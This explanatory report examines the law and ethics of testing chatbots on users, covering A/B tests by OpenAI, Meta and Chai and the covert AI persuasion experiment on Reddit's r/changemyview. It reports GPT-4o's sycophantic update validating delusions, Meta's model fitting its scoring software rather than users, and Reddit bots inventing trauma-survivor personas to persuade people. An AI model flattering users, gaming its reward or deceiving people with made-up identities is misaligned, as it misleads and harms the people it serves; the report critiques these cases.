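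A similar complaint today would face another obstacle, because Maryland's law automatically adopts changes to the federal rule, and the revised rule exempts some "benign behavioral interventions" if the person agrees in advance. Meyer notes that it was unclear whether accepting a company's general terms would count as agreeing. If it did, many tests of a chatbot's tone on adults might be exempt even under Grimmelmann's reading.

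### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a much broader power, over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. That power applies regardless of whether an experiment is research or who funded it. But the FTC has to show that the company misled or harmed people, and randomly assigning users to two versions of a product does not necessarily do either.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be enough. In their letter to the FTC, Grimmelmann and Henry argued that reasonable consumers would want to know about research on them before deciding whether to use a service. A survey by Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo gives this some support. Of the respondents who had heard of the contagion study, 57% would not have wanted someone they cared about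 to be in it, but people who dislike an experiment may not leave Facebook over it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained separately about Facebook's data policy, which the researchers had relied on as users' consent. Kuhs (2016) recounts in *Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing* that the version in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added a mention of research four months later, in a list of "internal operations" that also included testing and service improvement.

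OkCupid looks more vulnerable to an FTC case than Facebook because it gave people false match scores. A case against a false statement is usually simpler to make than one against an omission.

Unfairness has a stricter test. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Users can't avoid an experiment they don't know about, so that condition is easy to meet, but substantial injury is harder to show. The contagion study changed about one word in a thousand, and under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional impact ordinarily doesn't make a practice unfair. Risks to health and safety do count, so a companion app that tested a version likely to encourage self-harm could face a serious unfairness claim.

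The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against either company over these experiments. Kuhs objects that this leaves users with redress only case by case, after somebody has found out about an experiment and complained. The FTC can look for problems itself by ordering companies to answer questions, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children. The FTC may learn from such orders about experiments that users never hear of, but the orders don't require companies to tell the users.

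### European privacy law

European companies have to start from a different place, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits any use of personal data without a lawful basis. An A/B test uses personal data when it records which version a person received and what that person then did. A company can choose between three realistic bases:

| Lawful basis | What the company must show | Does it suit an A/B test? |
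|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users freely agreed to this specific use and can withdraw | Yes, but some will refuse, and those who agree may be unusual |
| Contract | It needs the data to provide the service the user signed up for | Rarely, because the service works without the test |
| Legitimate interests | It has a lawful aim, needs the data for it, and users' rights don't outweigh it | Usually the best fit, if the test is mild and uses little data |

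The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in 2019 that a contract with users would not generally be an appropriate legal basis for using their data to improve a service. That leaves most companies relying on "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its own interest against its users' rights. Because the company does the weighing itself, it can easily judge too much in its own favor. In a 2023 case about Meta combining people's data from different sources, the EU's highest court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could justify Meta's processing, given its scale, its impact on users and the fact that they wouldn't expect it.

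A company that relies on legitimate interests must say so in its privacy notice and let users object. It doesn't have to announce each experiment, so users may only ever see a line about using data to test and improve the service.

Privacy law is stricter about data on health, political opinions, religion and sex life. A legitimate interest isn't enough to use such data, and a company will often need explicit consent. This matters a lot for chatbots, because people tell them about their illnesses and marriages. It also makes it easier to measure whether a chatbot keeps people coming back than whether it makes them ill. A company testing a warmer tone can probably count visits without using sensitive data, but it will probably need such data if it uses software to judge from conversations whether users are becoming depressed.

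The GDPR regulates the use of data, not experiments as such, but the two are connected. Felten (2015) argues that an A/B test can affect privacy even when the company collects no more data than before. A company that already records visits can vary its chatbot's tone and learn which kinds of users return more often when the chatbot is affectionate. Those users never told the company this about themselves and might prefer that it not know.

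In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would define scientific research and state that work can qualify even if it also serves a commercial interest. This would help companies because the GDPR gives research some privileges, such as more freedom to reuse data collected for another purpose. The proposal has not become law. To qualify, the work would have to aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field, so the definition would cover fewer product tests than the phrase "commercial interest" suggests. Facebook might have argued that the contagion study had the required aim, but it would have struggled to show that the study followed the field's ethical standards.

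### The EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

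A slightly warmer chatbot falls far short of this threshold. A version that told isolated users their friends didn't care about them, in order to keep them talking, might well be illegal. Calling it an experiment wouldn't help, because the Act's exemption for testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But a violation would be hard to prove, because the best evidence that a chatbot distorts decisions and causes harm would often be a randomised comparison, and usually only the company has one.

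Articles 60 and 61 are closer to the rules that university researchers follow. They allow a company to test a high-risk AI system on real people before showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The company must submit a plan to a regulator and get approval, which in most cases it can assume if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent after being told the test's aims, conditions and duration, and their right to refuse. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data.

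These rules are stricter than any that applied to Facebook, but they don't cover an ordinary chatbot test, for two reasons. First, "high-risk" refers to particular uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. General conversation isn't on the list, although a system intended to influence how people vote is. Second, these articles concern temporary tests to check whether a system complies with the Act before it goes on the market. They don't apply to a company comparing two tones of a chatbot it released last year.

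In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments also agreed, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Articles 60 and 61, real-world testing | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
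| Main duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay to the high-risk requirements probably makes Articles 60 and 61 less important for now. They let a company test a system before it meets those requirements, but a company has little reason to accept the articles' conditions until the requirements apply.

### What is left for a test of a chatbot's tone

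So neither the Common Rule nor the AI Act's rules on manipulation and real-world testing prevent the company with the warmer chatbot from experimenting on its users, and Maryland's law probably doesn't either.

Recent state laws on companion chatbots add little. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require operators to have safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people, in at least some circumstances, that they are talking to a machine. Neither requires an operator to disclose that it is running an experiment, but both limit what it can test. Every version of the chatbot has to comply, so a company couldn't remove the suicide safeguards for half its users to see what happened.

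Users also agree to the company's terms of service. Kuhs describes such terms as take-it-or-leave-it contracts that users typically accept without reading and that most social media companies reserve the right to revise without notice. The terms may well be enough to make a mild test lawful as a matter of contract, but they are no closer to informed consent than Facebook's data policy was.

General consumer law matters more if the product turns out to hurt people. In August 2026 the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) described a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, subject to court approval, between Meta and 47 states, Washington, D.C. and several territories. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive and misleading the public about their safety. Meta would have to limit children to two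 hours a day across both services, and an independent auditor would regularly check whether the new features work. The accusations concerned Meta's product design and public statements, and the announcement doesn't mention A/B tests. But the states stressed that Meta had documented the harm internally. If a company runs a careful experiment, finds that its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier and releases it anyway, it has created evidence against itself. Ideally this encourages companies to fix the chatbot, but it might also discourage them from studying whether it causes harm.

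Finally, a company can adopt its own policy, which might set up a review panel, rule out certain experiments or let users opt out. In most cases no law requires any of these. A published promise has some legal force, because breaking it may be deceptive and the FTC can then act. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

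## How do AI companies test chatbots on the people who use them?

The law leaves most decisions about testing to the company, so users depend on how carefully the company makes them. OpenAI has described its process in some detail, mainly because the process failed in April 2025. An update did well in testing but, once released, made ChatGPT flatter people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

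### From training to release

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company begins an update by training the model further, first on examples of ideal answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into a single candidate update.

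The candidate model first goes through offline tests, which involve no users. It answers standard sets of questions on maths, coding and general chat, and OpenAI checks how it handles subjects such as suicide. Employees who know how the company wants the model to behave also talk to it, which they call a "vibe check". In early 2025 the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI had no equally formal way to stop a launch because of a model's personality.

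If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI gives it to a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the new model to everyone.

Meta also tested its AI characters on users. Nie and colleagues report that even before the public launch in July 2024, the company tried three early versions on random online users, but the groups were too small to give clear results.

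### When users' reactions become training data

An ordinary A/B test ends with a decision about which version to keep, but a chatbot company can also use people's reactions to train the next version, which it then tests the same way.

Meta repeatedly tested its chatbots on users. After releasing a model, it logged millions of conversations and filtered them for privacy and safety. Annotators ranked or rewrote the model's replies, sometimes after reading a real user's complete conversation. Meta also trained software to predict how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would send a heart emoji. It eventually chose training examples for the next model based on two of these predictions, whether the user would write back within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

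The strongest releases raised the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) by up to 8.8%, and its depth (how much they used them) by up to 19.4%. Depth is a slightly misleading measure, because Meta calculates it only for people who used the characters during the test. If a new model attracts many casual users, average depth can fall even if nobody uses the characters less.

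The cycle can also fail at its own goal. Before Meta released the one version that reduced depth, its scoring software rated that version's replies above those of the previous model 70.7% of the time on prompts from live traffic. Training had apparently fitted the model to the software more than to the users. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

This makes it hard to separate the service from the experiment. Someone who gives a thumbs-down is complaining about an answer and also labelling training data. People in the control group help train the next model too. If users reward warmth, training will make the model warmer, even if nobody has hypothesised that warmer replies bring people back. The choice that matters most to users is then which reactions to reward, and engineers may make that choice long before any A/B test.

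Meta randomly assigns users to different versions of its characters, measures how often they return and uses the results to design the next versions. This goes further than the ordinary way businesses learn from customers, as when a restaurant drops an unpopular dish. Meta also published the results as a contribution to science. This leaves little distinction between improving a service and doing research, though the US rules depend on one.

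### Chai's tests of engaging chatbots

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, was open about wanting to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes A/B tests on the app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot ran on a small model that is now long outdated. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a second model, trained on users' past behaviour, picked the one to send.

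Chai tried three versions of this second model. It randomly divided new users into groups of at least 10,000, followed them for thirty days and compared them with people whose chatbot had no second model.

| Replies that the second model favoured | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Those likely to keep the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
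| Those that users were unlikely to ask the chatbot to rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Those likely to do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would make it 13. Favouring replies that kept the conversation going produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so conversation length was a poor guide even to Chai's commercial interests.

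The paper's results warrant some caution. Its abstract mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the body is about 54%, and that came partly from switching to a different chatbot. In a few places the text still has "X%" where a result should be. The retention test is more convincing, because the groups were large and the 30.3% gain was far larger than its 4.5-point margin of error.

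Chai also deliberately delayed the chatbot's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. The harm was trivial, but Meyer defends A/B tests on the assumption that nobody knows which version is worse. That defence doesn't cover this test, because few people would choose a slower chatbot.

A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), acknowledged that retention may not match what matters. It instead measured average time spent per visiting user, which also does not show whether the chatbot benefited users.

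### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

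The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it added in a longer account that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings likely contributed, but this has not been proven.

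People who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the favourable A/B results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation of the company. The Decoder's summary of that investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that users came back more often to a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. It adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the company overruled the team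 responsible for ChatGPT's tone after seeing that users kept returning.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Times reported that the tone team had found HH too sycophantic. Perhaps the team gave its warning outside the formal tests. If the Times is right, OpenAI's problem was more that it gave too little weight to the people who noticed the fault than that it failed to notice it.

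OpenAI promised several changes. It would:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users choose to try a model early and give feedback
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The alpha phase comes closest of these to informed consent, but OpenAI presented it as an addition to its testing and did not promise to ask people before putting them in an ordinary A/B test.

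### What a test of approval misses

User approval is worth measuring because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a company that ignored its users' preferences would make worse products. But people can like an answer that is bad for them. Someone who wants to quit a job in a rage may immediately give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages it, months before the consequences appear.

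As in Facebook's experiment, an average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 100,000 people try a new version and it feeds dangerous delusions in 100 of them. Even if all 100 gave up the chatbot, the return rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a slight improvement for everyone else would cancel out. But a person convinced that the chatbot is revealing the secrets of the universe will probably come back more often, which counts as a success in the test.

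The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, since it lasted only a few days. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis, because some of the people might have become ill anyway. A randomised comparison could help to answer that, but only if it measured people's mental health.

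OpenAI also has commercial reasons to give people what they like. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. It is reasonable to argue that adults should be able to choose a friendly chatbot, but that argument supports a setting people select better than a default the company has tuned to bring them back.

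### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a randomised trial that measured well-being directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they enrolled 2,539 American adults, gave them specially configured ChatGPT accounts and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked).

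By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who chatted more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers hadn't randomised how long people chatted, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

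The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people with either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people with text. With the engaging voice, dependence was about 0.1 points lower on a five-point scale. But the engaging voice also made people talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 with text. If talking more makes people dependent, adjusting for time hides any harm the voice did by keeping them talking.

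Only 981 people finished the study and met its conditions, which included using the assigned version and completing the surveys. If one version led more unhappy people to drop out than another, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable. The groups were also fairly small, with about 327 people per version. By Lehr's rule, the smallest reliably detectable effect at that size is about d = 0.22, although adjusting for people's starting scores would have made smaller effects detectable.

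OpenAI also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search over 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or pet names. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode most closely. Most of these users rarely showed any given sign, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. A random sample of a thousand ChatGPT users would include few such people, so a trial of that size can easily miss effects on them.

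The two methods also produced different results when comparing voice with text. In an earlier sample of ordinary conversations, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between the two, text conversations contained more of these signs overall. Phang and colleagues concluded that people looking for emotional contact tend to choose voice, which someone with only the logs could easily have mistaken for an effect of voice itself.

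Only OpenAI held the platform conversations, so only it could have analysed them. Its own staff did the analysis, although the MIT researchers advised on an accompanying survey. MIT also needed OpenAI for the trial, because OpenAI configured the accounts and removed identifying details from the conversations before handing them over.

The two parts of the study handled consent differently. Participants in the trial gave explicit informed consent and received $100 if they finished, and an institutional review board approved the trial. For the platform analysis, OpenAI relied on its policy on user data. It asked users whether they wanted to fill in the survey, but the paper describes no such choice about having their conversations classified. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations for the study, and only the resulting labels were stored. The difference in consent seems reasonable,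 because the analysis changed nothing for users, while the trial might have made some participants lonelier.

Phang and colleagues went further, writing that platform users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment relating to emotional well-being. Whether this would cover the GPT-4o test that spring depends on what counts as such an experiment. OpenAI's account mentions no opt-in, and the company could say the test had nothing to do with well-being because it measured approval and use. Yet the version under test turned out to reinforce people's negative emotions. If the rule applied only when companies set out to measure well-being, they would have a reason to avoid measuring it.

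### What companies reveal about live tests

Companies have published enough to show that they test chatbots' behaviour on the public, but the details vary a lot.

| Company | What it tested | Size and length | Main measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Choosing replies that keep users engaged | At least 10,000 new users per group, 30 days | Conversation length and retention |
| Meta, 2024–25 | New models for AI characters | Typically 10% of traffic per group, 7 days | Breadth and depth of engagement |
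| OpenAI, April 2025 | An update to GPT-4o | "A small number" of users, length not given | Ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use |

None of these tests used well-being as a main measure of success. Chai and Meta published their results as engineering achievements, in papers on making chatbots more engaging. Nie and colleagues also reported their failed version, which helps explain how this kind of training goes wrong.

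After a public backlash, OpenAI published two accounts that openly admitted the mistake but gave no results from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether the test was too small to reveal the problem or measured the wrong things. OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" without saying how they changed. People had returned to the chatbot more often, which the public learned only because employees talked to the Times.

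OpenAI's promise to announce updates to ChatGPT will help people who notice that it has changed. But if the company tests a version on some users and then rejects it, perhaps because it harmed them, the promise doesn't require OpenAI to tell them.

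## What must university researchers do first, and what went wrong on Reddit?

OpenAI could try a new version of ChatGPT on its users as soon as its own staff thought the model was ready. A university researcher running the same test would first have to explain to an ethics committee what she planned to do and why she wouldn't ask users for permission. A team linked to the University of Zurich went through such a review in 2024, disregarded important parts of the committee's advice, and secretly used AI bots to argue with people on Reddit.

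### What a review board asks

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants to know whether a warmer chatbot makes people lonelier. She writes a protocol that sets out who will take part, what the chatbot will do, what she will record and what she will tell participants. Staff at the university's institutional review board (IRB) decide how much scrutiny the study needs. Some low-risk studies are exempt from most of the Common Rule's requirements. Others go to one or two experienced board members, and the rest go to the full board. Many universities apply a similar process to research that the rule doesn't cover.

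The board checks that the researcher has reduced the risks where she can and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge. It also checks that she has chosen participants fairly and will protect their privacy. For this study it would probably ask what happens if someone tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and whether people who are already depressed should take part.

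Researchers must normally tell participants what the study is for, how long it lasts, what might go wrong, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty. The board can approve the study, demand changes or reject it, and university officials can't overrule a rejection. Researchers need the board's permission before changing an approved study, unless the change protects participants from immediate danger.

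All these questions concern the individuals in the study. The rule doesn't require the board to consider how an experiment might affect the community where it takes place, though that effect is what upset people most on Reddit.

### When researchers can skip consent

People who know that a chatbot is trying to flatter them will probably respond differently. US rules therefore allow a board to waive consent, or to let researchers leave something out of their explanation, if the study meets these conditions:

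- It involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants further information afterwards.

Minimal risk means the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine medical and psychological tests. A study that shows people the kind of thing they already see online can often meet this standard. The rule doesn't define "practicably", but boards commonly require that asking for consent would spoil the study, not just that it would be expensive or that people might refuse. The words "whenever appropriate" leave the board some discretion over debriefing.

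Researchers can typically use outright deception only in very specific circumstances, as Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. A common compromise is to tell people that they are in a study but hide its exact purpose. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, two Irish researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, describe studies of fake news in which participants are told only that the subject is news consumption. Participants can still refuse, although they don't know everything they are agreeing to.

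Researchers who only read public posts often don't mention ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which 13.9% of studies using Reddit data contained a term such as "institutional review board". Some of the other studies may have had a review that the researchers didn't report.

### A permitted experiment on 15 million people

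A university team can sometimes experiment on millions of people without asking any of them. For *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, Çat, Chang and colleagues (2024) bought ads that appeared in the feeds of 14.93 million Meta users in Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States between October 2021 and January 2022. Each ad linked to a government site where people could sign up for a COVID-19 vaccine.

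Meta's A/B testing tool for advertisers randomly assigned each user a version of the ad. The placebo version had only a picture and the link. Other versions added a message, such as "Protect lives in your family" or the statistic that 87% of people had already had the vaccine or planned to. No message significantly raised clicks in all six countries. The appeal to family raised clicks in Taiwan and Turkey, while the 87% figure reduced them in Taiwan, and two of the messages reduced them in the United States.

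The IRB at the University of Texas at Austin found the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent. They explained that Meta handled all contact with users and gave the team only totals, not data about individuals.

That is a good answer to worries about privacy, but it doesn't explain why people needn't agree to the experiment itself. Facebook left the same gap when it defended the emotional contagion study by saying that software had counted the words. A better justification for the vaccine study is that any health charity could have shown everyone any of these ads without objection, which is the situation Meyer had in mind when she defended A/B tests. There was still a slight risk that an ad would put someone off getting vaccinated. But only 18 to 192 people clicked for every 100,000 the ads reached, so even a message that backfired changed very few people's behaviour.

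The researchers gave up a lot of control in return. Meta does not fully reveal how its tool assigns users, so Çat and colleagues could look for signs of bias but not inspect the method. Because they measured clicks, they also couldn't tell whether anyone got vaccinated.

### Why Zurich's committee could only advise

European countries organise ethics review differently and give committees different powers. Sweden's Ethical Review Act requires approval from a national authority for research that uses sensitive personal data, such as political opinions, or that aims to influence participants physically or psychologically. A secret test of political persuasion would almost certainly need that approval.

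In Switzerland the subject of the study matters more. The federal Human Research Act requires approval from a cantonal ethics committee for research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants to its arts and social sciences committee, says that studies of behaviour alone usually fall outside the Act. A study of whether a chatbot makes people clinically depressed would therefore need cantonal approval, while a study of whether it changes their politics would go to the faculty committee. That committee can only make recommendations, according to the university.

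Its guide requires participants to agree before a study begins, and online researchers can't treat a person's decision to continue as consent. Researchers who deceive people must tell them so immediately after collecting the data and explain why. If they collected data covertly, they also need each person's written permission to use it. This version of the guide dates from September 2025, some months after the Reddit experiment, so the wording may have differed when the team applied.

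The guide also allows group applications, which cover several studies for up to four years, including some that the researchers haven't fully planned. Researchers need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they check this themselves. This saves paperwork when a psychologist adjusts a questionnaire, but it is much less suitable for a secret experiment on a public forum. The Reddit team cited a provision like this when the forum's moderators complained.

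### The experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum had almost 4 million members, and its public record of who had persuaded whom made it attractive to researchers. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team ran semi-automated accounts there without telling anyone.

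The researchers described their experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous draft. An AI model first screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models lacked. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and reading difficulty.

In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in both conditions. In the third, "community aligned" condition, it used a version of GPT-4o that it had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

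The system wrote 16 possible replies to each post. A model compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until one was left. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and the system posted it after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes, to make the account look less like a bot.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the author | 18.0% | 13–25% |
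| AI with only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum. In their ranking, the personalised AI did better than 99% of people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and 98% of the "experts" who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

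The profiling attracted the most alarm, but there is little sign that it made the replies more persuasive. The gap between the personalised and generic replies was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the three groups were about equal in size. The team could have learned almost as much about AI persuasion without profiling anyone.

### How many posts, comments and accounts?

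Reports of the experiment give different numbers, mostly because they count different things. The bots replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 for analysis.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments in total, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The bots probably wrote several comments in some discussions, which would explain why there were more comments than posts. The success rates imply only about 70 deltas on the 478 posts, so the other deltas presumably came from discarded posts or comments that the main analysis left out.

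The number of accounts also varies. Ho reports in a Washington Post story, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, that the researchers started with 34. Within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, so they could still read the forum but other members couldn't see what they wrote. The other 13 kept posting. The researchers said they made 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total across all accounts, because 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day.

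### Was the comparison with humans fair?

The researchers discarded 55% of the posts they had replied to, which could have distorted the results. If authors or moderators tend to delete discussions that go badly, the remaining posts will include too many people who were open to persuasion. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 6.6% (70 out of 1,061), still more than twice the human rate.

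The human figure also has problems. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI but none to human writers. They compared the bots with everyone who had replied directly to a post on the forum, including people who hastily wrote a single sentence. For each AI reply, another AI model picked the best of 16 drafts and a researcher checked it. The bots also answered quickly, although the results reportedly held up when the researchers adjusted for timing.

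The ranking against experts is fairer, because people with 30 deltas have shown they can argue. They could also choose which discussions to join, while the bots had to answer whatever came up after filtering, so the AI's performance is more impressive.

But some of the bots invented personal experience of the subject under discussion, which an honest commenter wouldn't do. No condition banned this, so the study can't show how many deltas the bots won through better arguments rather than made-up stories. This matters less to someone worried about propagandists, who would lie too, than to someone who wants to know how persuasive an openly labelled chatbot is.

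The forum's moderators also complained that the team had used several models, which is a fair criticism of one comparison. Training on successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive, but that condition used only GPT-4o while the others used three models, so the choice of models might explain the difference.

A delta also shows only that somebody publicly conceded a point. That is better evidence than many laboratory studies have, but nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) noted that some of the "human" comments may have come from AI as well.

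The researchers wrote that members never raised concerns that the team's comments might be AI-generated, and warned that bots could blend seamlessly into online communities. Their draft doesn't mention that Reddit had blocked most of the accounts. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported Reddit's statement that it had identified most of them before the team came forward. Reddit's systems may have reacted to the new accounts' behavior rather than their prose, so members could still have been as easy to fool as the researchers thought. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asked why Reddit left the other accounts active until the moderators complained, when it had already caught so many.

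The main finding is probably right in direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, later found the same advantage over skilled people such as champion debaters. Their result also weakens the case for a secret experiment, since others could reach a similar conclusion without one.

### Invented survivors and a false claim of consent

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators believed the bots had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. The bots posed as a trauma counsellor, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one claimed to have been abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, and used the story to play down the harm. A human had supposedly checked every comment for harmful content, so either a researcher read this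 one and thought it acceptable, or the checks were poor.

Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes a prompt the research team planned, which allowed the model to make up a persona but not to lie about facts. That distinction doesn't work well on a forum where people treat personal experience as evidence. A reader who changes her mind about sexual assault because of a made-up survivor's story has relied on a false factual claim.

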